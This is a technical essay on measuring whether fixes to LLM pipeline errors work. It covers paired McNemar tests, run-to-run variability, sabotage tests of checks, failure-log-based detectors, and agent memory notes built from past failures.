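The two fixes that remove the most errors on their own remove the fewest as a pair, because both catch invented sources. All three fixes together remove 67% of errors. The team does not yet have a fix for wrong calculations.

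The formula can understate what two fixes do together. If the citation lookup misses 10% of invented sources, the passage check misses 20%, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 2%. The formula can overstate the combined effect if the fixes interfere with each other. It also treats all errors as equally harmful, though a team can multiply each *p*ᵢ by the average harm from an error in that class.

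### Evidence that fixes are selective

Arbuzov and colleagues collected 28 published results on techniques that target particular kinds of error. One technique, Program of Thoughts, has the model write a program for a calculation, which a computer then runs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, calculation errors fell from 30% of failures to none. Of the failures that remained, 62% were reasoning errors and 36% were misunderstandings of the question.

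Other techniques have similar limits. Constrained decoding blocks any token that would break a required format, so it eliminates format errors but doesn't prevent false content. Running a model's code and returning the error messages to the model helped it fix syntax and reference errors, but not logic errors. Arbuzov and colleagues found no technique for four of ErrorAtlas' 17 error categories, including choosing a bad way to break down a problem.

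After a fix, a class of error can make up a larger share of the remaining failures without becoming more common. Suppose 100 failures include 30 calculation errors and 43 reasoning errors. Removing every calculation error raises the share of reasoning errors from 43% to 61%, even though their number has not changed. A log should therefore record the number of errors in each class and the number of cases tested, so that readers can tell whether another class became more common.

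The 28 results also can't be compared directly, because they come from different models and tasks, and some are falls in a particular error while others are rises in overall accuracy. A collection of successful techniques will also tend to leave out the ones that failed. A team can use it to choose which fix to try, but has to measure the effect on its own pipeline.

### Fixes that interfere with each other

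Two changes that each help can do harm when combined. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested this with models that had to put their reasoning and answer into labeled fields. The reasoning field was normally called "steps". Le replaced this name with an instruction to solve the problem step by step, making the change in the prompt's description of the format, in the field name the software forced the model to write, or in both.

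| Accuracy on GSM8K | Neither change | Prompt only | Field name only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 77.6% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5% | 63.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% |

If the effects added up, both changes together would have raised Qwen2.5-3B to about 82%. It scored 73%, nearly 9 points lower and below its score with neither change. With Llama 3.2 3B, the new field name greatly lowered the score on its own but helped when combined with the prompt change. Of the seven models Le tested on GSM8K, three did worse than the sum of the effects, three did better and one matched it. On a harder set of math problems, most of the interactions were too small to distinguish from chance.

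Arbuzov and colleagues expect interference mainly between fixes that use the same channel, such as two instructions to the same model. They expect the effects of fixes at different stages, such as retrieval and constrained decoding, to roughly add up. This is plausible, but one of the main results they cite comes from a system in which several model calls vote on each step, and they acknowledge that this result does not test the point directly. To check properly whether two fixes interfere, a team has to test four versions of the pipeline: with neither fix, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. Three fixes would require eight versions.

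### Running the same cases before and after

The basic way to test a fix is to run the old and new versions of the pipeline on the same cases, for example a set of 200.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 142 | 8 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

Accuracy rose from 75% to 81%. McNemar's test, published in 1947, excludes the 172 cases on which both versions had the same result and uses only the 28 on which they differed, called discordant pairs. If the fix made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favor either version. The chance that at least 20 of the 28 would favor the new version is then 1.8%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. McNemar's original statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, here (20 − 8)²/28, or 5.1.

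The same rise in accuracy would be less convincing if the fix had corrected 40 cases and broken 28. A split at least that favorable would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Ignoring the pairing is also a mistake, because a test that treated the two runs as separate samples of 200 would put the probability for the original table at about 7%, and the team might discard a useful fix. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact version of McNemar's test to find small losses of accuracy after engineers compress a model or change the software that runs it.

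The results for the old version should come from new runs, not from the failure log, because a case that fails only sometimes may succeed on a rerun without any fix. The test set also needs cases that the old version usually gets right, because a set of only failures cannot show what the fix breaks.

### Repeating the runs

Results can change even when the pipeline does not. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions, 1.3% of its scores flipped between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or serving software, which in theory should not affect the answers, flipped up to 2.8%. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this with flaky tests in ordinary software, which pass on one run and fail on the next.

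*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) explains that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed, so it does not measure how much another run would differ. A team can instead run each version several times and compare success rates case by case. For scores that are not simply right or wrong, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which randomly swaps the labels "old" and "new" and checks how often this produces a difference as large as the one observed.

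*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. Suppose a team requires a success rate of 85% and an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs. The observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the result is inconclusive.

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. That is about right for a drop from a known rate of 90% to 80%, but a drop from 60% to 50% would take about 210 runs. At $5 to $15 a run for complex agents, 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments.

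Some fixes can be tested without new model calls. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays part of a recorded failure and runs the rest with the new code. In one example, a user wants to sell about $1,000 of stock, but a tool reads the amount as 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test sends the model's recorded request to the repaired tool and checks that the tool blocks the sale. In all six of the paper's incidents, the test failed with the faulty tool and passed with the repaired one.

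Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents along with their repairs and tests, and simulated the model calls, so their results confirm that the method works but not how many real failures it would catch. The method suits repairs to the code around a model. Changing the prompt alters what the model writes, so testing a prompt change still takes repeated live calls.

### Checking for new errors

A fix can cause a worse failure than the one it repairs. In Wu's personal-assistant system, a helper program meant to fix a silent failure passed on its exit codes in a way that stopped twenty other scripts partway through without an alert.

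A fix can also move an error instead of removing it. One nightly job in the same system took nearly all its citations from a single month, because it always sampled from one end of an archive. Wu reports in the October follow-up that the first repair passed 22 new tests but only moved the bias to the other end. The tests checked the sampling mechanism but not which months the user would see. One test used an archive so small that the job included all of it, so the faulty sampling never ran.

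After this, Wu required tests to check the user's output first and to use data of realistic size. Wu also required a search for the same fault elsewhere in the pipeline. The job turned out to have a second cutoff, which dropped the last four sources in an alphabetical list, but the footer still included them in its count of 19 sources analyzed.

A test of overall accuracy can miss damage to one error class. Kübler and colleagues give a related example with benchmark tasks. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.11 percentage points across all six tasks, which chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.21). Their "max drop" test, which looks at the task with the strongest evidence of decline, did flag it (*p* = 0.014). A team can apply the same test to error classes. For each class, it computes

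*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*)

where *b* is the number of cases that became wrong and *c* the number that became right. It then takes the largest *z* and simulates how large the maximum would be if nothing had changed. The simulation is necessary because separate tests of 20 classes at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time, if the classes were independent.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping examples that rarely flip, since they lengthen the test but add little information. On one benchmark, this nearly halved the number of questions and kept more than 85% of the flips. This makes sense for detecting the effects of compression, but a new instruction can break cases that were previously always right, so a team testing a prompt should keep some of those cases.

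### When an error does not return

If an error has not come back since the fix, the fix may have worked, or there may have been too few cases to tell. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact calculation for medical trials in which no patient has an adverse event. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent cases is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

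π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 60, the limit is 4.9%. The "rule of three" approximates it as 3/*n*, which gives 5% here. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well when *n* is greater than 30.

Suppose an error occurred in 2% of cases before the fix. After 60 cases without a recurrence, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 5%, which is higher than the original rate. A useless fix would produce the same result 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰). Bringing the limit below 2% would take 149 cases without a recurrence, and showing that the fix had removed at least 90% of the errors would take about 1,500.

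Testing a fix is much more efficient with cases that tend to trigger the error. If the old version failed on half of a set of such cases, 60 cases without a failure indicate that the new version's failure rate is below about 5%, a reduction of at least 90%. This result applies only to the kinds of cases in the set.

The limit also assumes that somebody would have noticed a recurrence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical studies to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for events before interpreting a report of none. If a detector catches only half of the errors in a class, the upper limit after 60 cases without an alarm is about 10%, not 5%.

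### Other explanations for a change

An error class may shrink after a fix for unrelated reasons. The provider may have updated the model, users may be asking different questions, or a detector may have stopped working. Teams also tend to fix a class after an unusually bad month. If a class averages four errors a month and rises to nine by chance, the next month will probably have fewer whatever the team does.

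Bhardwaj illustrates the effect of a model update with an agent that routes customer-support tickets. After a prompt change on Monday, the agent routes 93% of tickets correctly. By Wednesday the provider has silently updated the model, and the figure is 71%. Someone who compared only the dates might blame the prompt, and an update can also make a useless fix look effective.

Running the old and new versions during the same period helps show how much of an improvement comes from the fix. Suppose the old version had an error rate of 12% in March and the new version has 6% in April. If the team also runs the old version on a random share of April's cases and finds 7%, the fix accounts for only about one percentage point of the six-point improvement.

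The effects of changes made close together are harder to separate. In a postmortem from April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding assistant, Claude Code, to three changes: a new default for reasoning effort, a caching bug and an instruction to write less. Each affected a different share of users at a different time, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The company began investigating in early March and reversed the last change, the instruction to write less, on April 20. That instruction had harmed coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so testing it alone might have missed the problem.

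Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), employees were using different builds from the public, the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. The company plans to run broader tests for every change to the system prompt and to release changes gradually. Releasing one change at a time, to a random group of users, would also help show the effect of each change.

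### Point fixes, general rules and automatic scans

A fix that works in one place may leave the same fault elsewhere. Wu distinguishes three stages in how a team learns from a failure:

1. A point fix repairs the fault where it occurred.
2. A general rule, which Wu calls a meta-rule, describes the mistake so that people can avoid it elsewhere.
3. An automatic scan searches all the code for violations of the rule, both when somebody changes the code and in a daily audit.

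For example, a script in Wu's system used a Python module without importing it, and somebody added the missing line. Two days later, an automated tool made the same mistake in eight other scripts. A guard caught the resulting errors and skipped the new validation code in all eight, and every test still passed. The fix had been recorded only as a change to one file, so nothing stopped the tool from repeating the mistake. A later scan checked every script for missing imports.

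By the end of the eight-week study, the system had 23 general rules and 14 scans. Wu reports that every recurrence followed a point fix, and that no mistake recurred once its rule had become a scan.

The explanation is plausible, because a scan checks every file while a rule depends on someone remembering it. But Wu does not report how many chances each mistake had to recur, so the rule of three cannot give an upper limit on the recurrence rate. Some scans had existed for only part of the eight weeks. Mistakes that are easy to describe in code may also be easier to prevent by other means. The record is a good reason to automate a rule when doing so takes little work, but it does not measure how much scans reduce errors.

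### An audit of 15 incidents

Partway through the study, Wu and the AI coding assistant reviewed the system's automatic checks against its first 15 incidents. For each incident, they asked whether the checks already in place could have caught it, why they had not, and whether guards added afterward would block the same kind of failure.

| Result | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checks would have prevented it | 0 of 15 | 0% |
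| Earlier checks would have given a partial warning | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| No earlier check covered that kind of problem | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Later guards would block at least half of the problem | 13 of 15 | 87% |

Wu concludes that such checks stop old failures from returning but do not predict new ones. Comparing 0% with 87% exaggerates the difference, because the 0% counts only full prevention and the 87% includes partial blocking, so it is fairer to compare 13% with 87%.

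Wu's choice of incidents also partly explains both results. The study includes only failures that got past the existing checks, so the prevention rate was almost certain to be low. The later guards were responses to these same 15 incidents, so a high score shows that they fit known cases but does not show that they would catch variations of them.

Wu and the assistant also deliberately introduced 16 faults, ten copied from known incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The checks missed some at first and caught all 16 only after Wu and the assistant added guards for those.

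The people who built the defenses also evaluated them, and nobody repeated the audit independently. With only 15 incidents, the 87% figure would have a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98% even if the incidents were a random sample. The audit does support the modest conclusion that, in this system, checks written for past failures rarely covered the next kind of failure. That is a reason to keep human review and random audits even when every automatic check passes.

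### Sabotage tests

A check that always passes looks the same as a check on a healthy system. Wu's system had 67 checks that could not fail. The program that ran them looked for their code in one field of a configuration file, but the code was in a field with a different name. The program therefore ran `exec("")`, which does nothing in Python and raises no error, so all 67 checks passed for months.

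A sabotage test exposed the problem. Wu had added a new rule and deliberately broken it to see whether its check would fail, but the check still passed. Wu now requires this test for every new guard. It has four steps:

1. Run the check on the working system and confirm that it passes.
2. Reintroduce the fault, preferably in a copy of the system.
3. Run the check again and confirm that it fails for the expected reason.
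4. Remove the fault and confirm that the check passes.

One scan looks for the logging fault that let error messages pass as results in the "platform crisis" incident. In a sabotage test of the scan, someone would delete the repair, `>&2`, from a copy of one script and see whether the scan reports the fault. Sabotage tests in Wu's system found checks that searched the code for a required phrase but matched the phrase in their own instructions.

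A test of a fix must introduce the fault at the point where it would really occur. Wu describes an alert that was meant to report when no language model was available. It searched a log for a phrase that the monitored program never wrote, so it could not have worked. Its unit test passed because the test itself wrote the phrase to the log. Disconnecting the models in a test copy of the system would have revealed the mistake.

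The reverse test is to switch off a check and see whether the fault gets through. Wu did this for six past failures, each time switching off the one detector meant to catch that failure. All six got through, which confirms that catching each failure depended on its detector.

Chawla and Koul automatically made 192 small changes to their repaired tools, such as replacing ">" with "≥", to check whether their tests would detect them. The tests detected 51 and missed 141. Of those missed, 110 could not affect the result on the recorded input, and 31 affected only details that the tests deliberately ignored. None of the 141 let the original unsafe action through. Tests that replayed every step from the recording detected none of the 192 changes, because they never ran the altered tool.

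The 110 changes show why one sabotage test is not enough for a check with a threshold. If a guard should block any sale above $10,000 and someone changes the limit to $100,000, the guard will still block a recorded sale of $190,000, so that test will miss the change. The team also needs test cases just above and just below the limit. If a detector catches only some errors, as a judge that reads summaries does, one successful sabotage test shows that it is running, but the team needs many planted or labeled errors to measure its recall.

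## Reusing the failure log

A log entry can stay useful after the team has fixed the fault and tested the fix. Engineers can base a new detector on it, use it to diagnose a similar failure, or use it to warn a model about the mistake before the model starts a task.

### Turning past incidents into detectors

The automatic scans in Wu's personal-assistant system search code for known mistakes. In the October follow-up, Wu describes an "observer" that searches the system's output instead. It runs once a day and looks for fail-plausible text. Five fixed rules, each based on past incidents, flag the following:

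- error codes, "Bad JSON" and other diagnostics in text meant for the user
- blogs or social media posts presented with phrases such as "research shows"
- exact phrases from earlier fabrications, such as the announcement of a release that never happened
- claims that something in one field "is essentially" something in another, without a required evidence label
- filler repeated three or more times, headings with no text under them, and separators where a value should be

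If a rule finds a match, a judge reads the output and has to quote its evidence. The software searches for each quotation word for word and discards any it can't find. If none is left, the judge's verdict becomes "clean".

The quotation rule prevents invented quotations but not misreadings of real ones. An early version of the observer read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact document. Because this sample ended mid-word, the observer reported that the document was cut off. The quoted fragment would have appeared in the document, so the rule alone might not have prevented the error. The software now marks any cuts it makes and notifies the judge.

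Wu tested the five rules, without the judge, on 14 texts.

| Texts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known fabrications | 6 | 6 |
| Legitimate outputs | 4 | 0 |
| Fabrications of a new kind | 4 | 0 |

The first result shows that the rules work on the incidents they came from. The second is weak evidence, because rules with a 53% false-alarm rate would still produce no false alarms in four texts about 5% of the time. The third was almost certain, because Wu chose fabrications that no rule covered, such as a made-up conference acceptance. A judge might flag some of these, but by default it runs only after a rule has found a match, so it would not have run on them.

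The observer also could not have observed 16 of Wu's 24 labeled incidents, because they left no text, and only three of the other eight were fully observable to it.

### Criteria fixed in advance

To limit their own bias, the people who built the observer wrote down the criteria for trusting it before they looked at the results. The observer first ran in "shadow" mode, in which its verdicts appeared in a report but did not affect quality scores or alerts. On the first day, it mistook repeated star ratings for filler. After a repair, it ran for 26 days without an alarm.

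The observer could leave shadow mode if it met three criteria:

- No recurring false alarm remained unrepaired.
- It had made at least one confirmed detection, or had raised no alarms during the trial.
- Days without alarms required almost no model calls.

A detector that could never raise an alarm would meet all three, so the earlier tests on known fabrications are essential for showing that the rules can find something.

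The observer went live in late July 2026. Wu set rules for analyzing the live results. These specified which days to count and how to classify alarms, and committed Wu to publishing even if nothing happened. The abstract states that the rules were final before the live period began, but the paper dates them to July 31, a few days into that period and before anyone had read the data.

In 12 days of live use, the observer raised no alarms, so its precision is undefined (0/0). Reporting "100% precision" because there were no false alarms would be wrong. The result shows that the observer did not overwhelm its users with alarms, but not whether there were no errors to find or the observer missed them.

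Later events suggest it did miss errors. By October 5, it had run for another 56 days without an alarm, but in August the operator noticed that a nightly digest had invented a credibility label and rated a social media source too highly. The five rules covered neither error, and Wu added a sixth the same day.

### Ten failures of the observer itself

The observer had ten silent failures of its own during the study.

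| Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Looked for the job list in the wrong place | Scanned three disabled jobs for five days and logged success |
| Read only the start of a document | Reported a complete document as cut off |
| Saved the results of preview runs | Mixed previews with live records |
| Ran its tests on live files | Added invented failures to the live history for about two months |
| Never loaded the setting for live mode | Would have stayed in shadow mode after the switch |
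| Added its verdicts after the scoring prompt was ready | Had no effect on scores for a day, although its report claimed otherwise |
| Attached the judge's confidence to the wrong verdict | Showed 90% confidence that an output was sound as 90% confidence that it was faulty |
| Ignored errors when saving the daily report | Would have recorded success on a day with no report |
| Ignored the dates when a feature was introduced and repaired | Twice accused a working feature of failing |
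| Used an outdated list of failure codes | Would have recorded a day of total parsing failure as normal |

People found these faults by reading the observer's reports critically, auditing its code and checking that the switch to live mode was connected before using it. A detector built from a log is therefore one more component to test and maintain. Wu kept the weekly human review but now directs it at new kinds of failure.

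### Consulting past failures

Engineers often search old incidents for a failure like the one they are investigating. *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* (Bui, Grintz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model could do this for SAP HANA, a commercial database. The software that builds, tests and releases the database has 64 steps, and an error in any of them stops the release. This software failed 76 times in six months, from 18 different causes.

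For each failure, the system found the log of the job that had failed and removed lines that also appeared in the last successful run. It kept lines containing words such as "error", with five lines on either side, and gave them to GPT-4o. The researchers then added up to three kinds of knowledge:

- Pipeline information described the structure of the pipeline and its naming conventions.
- Instructions listed the steps an experienced engineer would take and solutions to common failures.
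- Past records gave the cause, the telling log lines and the fix for up to three similar failures in the same job.

The researchers interviewed the engineer who had resolved each failure and compared the model's proposed fix with the real one. An exact fix contained the right actions and nothing unnecessary. An indirect fix solved the problem but took extra effort, and an incorrect fix omitted a needed action or recommended a harmful one. The study reports no separate score for the proposed causes.

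| Knowledge supplied | Exact | Indirect | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 13 | 50 |
| Pipeline information | 15 | 21 | 40 |
| Instructions | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Past records | 70 | 4 | 2 |
| Pipeline information and instructions | 33 | 33 | 10 |
| Pipeline information and past records | 70 | 6 | 0 |
| Instructions and past records | 70 | 6 | 0 |
| All three | 69 | 5 | 2 |

Giving the model past records raised the share of exact fixes from 17% to 92%, by far the largest improvement. Once it had them, the other two kinds of information added almost nothing.

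Bui and colleagues built the database of past records from the same 76 failures they asked the model to diagnose, and they do not mention holding any out. The model may therefore have received the recorded solution to the failure it was diagnosing, along with an instruction to follow past records exactly. If the researchers had replayed the failures in date order, at least 18 of the 76 would have had no matching record, because each was the first with its cause. The study shows that GPT-4o can find and apply a stored fix, but not how well it would handle a new failure.

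A separate test asked the model to find the failed job by following links from one log to the next. It found the right job in 64 cases without information about the pipeline and in 74 with it. In 10 of the 12 errors made without this information, the model had reached the right job but then guessed the name of a further job, which did not exist.

Some failures recur so often that calling a model for them is wasteful. Bui and colleagues plan to have ordinary software first look for a matching record, apply the old fix and restart the pipeline. The system would call the model only if there was no match or the restart failed. Each reuse would also test the stored fix.

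### Notes for coding agents

A team can also show a model its past errors before a task. Phoenix, in *Error Messages as Training Data*, recommends keeping a file called ERRORS.md with an entry for each recurring mistake. Each entry lists the symptom, an example of the bad code, the corrected code, the cause and the number of occurrences. Before a similar task, the developer copies the relevant entries into the prompt. Once a mistake has occurred more than five times, the team writes an automatic check for it. Phoenix says that such a file cut the share of errors recurring within 30 days from 60% to 15%, but gives no data.

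The closest controlled tests concern AGENTS.md and similar files, which give coding agents instructions about a project. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) compared four agents with and without such files on 438 tasks. Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 2 points on the other, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points and costs by up to 19%. None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant.

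The agents did follow the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that an agent could not learn from the rest of the project.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded 56% of the time with the full context file and 53% without it, while Codex succeeded 57% of the time with it and 59% without it. When the agents failed, it was mostly because they designed or wrote the code badly, not because they lacked a fact about the project. The study was small, and would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

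One file included a warning, similar to an entry in a failure log, that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With this file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. This comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri looked for the explanation after seeing the results. Still, it suggests that a specific warning can save time even if it doesn't raise the success rate.

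### Agent memory built from failures

Some agents write and retrieve their own notes. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a judge labeled each run as a success or a failure, and a model then extracted short lessons from both kinds of run. Before a new task, the agent received the most similar lessons. On web-browsing tasks, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

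Most of that gain came from successes. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Adding the lessons from failures therefore gained about six of 187 tasks. Adding failures to an older method, which stores successful routines, lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. A failed run contains both good and bad steps, so a method that presents past runs as examples to copy may pass on the mistakes. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that agents did not consistently learn from their own failures.

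How the agent updates its notes also affects its accuracy. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a method in which a model rewrote all its notes after each task. In one step the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% achieved without notes. The paper's own method adds and edits separate entries, each with a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. It raised the average score on AppWorld, a test with simulated apps, from 42.4% to 59.4%.

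Notes can do harm when the agent has no reliable way to tell whether it succeeded. In a test where the agent labeled financial terms and learned as it went, the same note-taking method raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when the agent had the correct answers to learn from, and lowered it to 67.3% when it didn't.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured the value of feedback more directly, using simulated bank customers. Mistral Large solved 1.6 times as many tasks when it could learn from a verdict of right or wrong after each attempt, and 2.6 times as many when it also received the correct actions after a failure. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system used in the study. Each task came up four times, so the result mostly shows whether an agent avoids repeating a mistake on the same task. Even with corrections, Mistral Large solved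 only 22 of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory.

Other tests found no benefit or a loss. Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, had GPT-4o-mini merge a simulated car into traffic. With one set of stored experiences, two kinds of memory raised the share of collision-free drives from 51% to about 67%. But irrelevant text of similar length raised it to 80%, and a short instruction to be cautious raised it to 98%. When they repeated the test with ten sets of experiences, each kind of memory did better than no memory on only one set. The model and task are far from a typical pipeline, but the test shows why a trial of error notes should include irrelevant text of the same length as a control.

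Stronger models seem to gain less from stored experience:

- In *LifeMem* (2026), GPT-4o-mini improved from 28.8 to 44.1, while a stronger DeepSeek model improved from 41.1 to 48.0.
- In *REM* (2026), the same notes helped mid-level coding agents and cost the strongest ones several points.
- In *XferAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored 48.2% on a set of general assistant tasks without memory. Every existing memory method lowered that score, although the paper's own method raised it to 52.2%.

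Notes from a failure log are most likely to help when they supply local facts that the model's training did not cover, such as that one company's API ignores a misnamed filter. A strong model's training may already cover the general lessons, in which case repeating them only distracts it. *REM* recommends a short trial of each model without memory before attaching any.

### How entries go out of date

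An entry describes the system as it was at the time of writing. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) points out that agents usually check a stored repair only once, when they save it, and cannot tell when it stops working. In an example from *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent stores a one-line note based on a record from day 31. A new record replaces the old one on day 68, but the note is unchanged on day 79. Its link to the old record is also still correct, so only a search for a newer record would reveal the problem.

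Detectors go out of date in the same way. One quality check in Wu's system used the ratio of rated items to supplied items, which became meaningless when the output format changed. Four months later, the check rejected a correct report as a parsing failure, so the user received only an alert.

A wrong diagnosis can spread through a log. Suppose an engineer blames a failed backup on file ownership when the real cause is a privacy rule. A model told to follow past records will probably propose the same repair the next time a backup fails. If somebody logs that proposal as a second diagnosis, the log will contain two entries that agree, although one is a copy of the other. An entry should therefore state whether its diagnosis came from new evidence or from an earlier entry.

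Tablan and colleagues limit this problem by allowing the agent to save a note only after it knows the outcome. If a run fails and the agent receives no correction, it may record what to avoid but not what to do instead.

Some notes remain useful after the model is replaced. In the same study, Mistral Large solved 22 percentage points more tasks with notes built by Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude gained 7 points from Mistral's notes. But Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which one model's notes made another perform worse than it did with none. A note that corrects an old model's habit, such as leaving out a required field, may add cost without helping a new model that doesn't have that habit.

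### When to retire an entry

Retiring an entry should mean taking it out of prompts, searches and live checks. The record should stay in the log, because the team needs it to count recurrences and recognize the fault if it returns.

*STALE* (2026) distinguishes three cases for an agent's memories, which also suit a failure log. If new evidence contradicts an entry, the system archives it. If an entry is no longer safe to use but nobody knows what should replace it, the system marks the current state as unknown. If there is too little evidence for a change, the entry stays. *EA-Graph* (2026) ties each stored claim to the code it was checked against, and withdraws the claim when that code changes instead of leaving the agent to judge it. Withdrawing the claim is sensible because agents often use doubtful data even when it comes with a warning.

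For a failure log, these ideas suggest the following rules:

- When code, a data source or an outside service named in an entry changes, mark the entry as unknown and keep it out of prompts until somebody has rerun the case.
- When a diagnosis proves wrong, archive the entry, link it to the correction and check every later entry that relied on it.
- When the model changes, run the relevant cases with and without the note, and remove the note if it makes no difference.
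- When an automatic check prevents the error, remove the note from the prompt but keep the check.
- When a detector has been silent for a long time, keep it if the fault could still occur and a sabotage test still sets it off. Retire it when the component it watches is gone.

A note may be what prevents an error from recurring, so a long period without the error is not enough reason to retire the note. Testing whether the note is still needed requires running the pipeline without it. If the error used to occur in 20% of runs, 14 such runs without a recurrence bring the 95% upper limit on the error's rate to 19%, barely below the old rate.

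Some of this upkeep can be automated. After finding that the observer's list of failure codes was outdated, Wu added a check that compares it with the codes the jobs can write. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining files of notes as carefully as configuration files, and describes an index of agent skills that contained three different totals for its contents.
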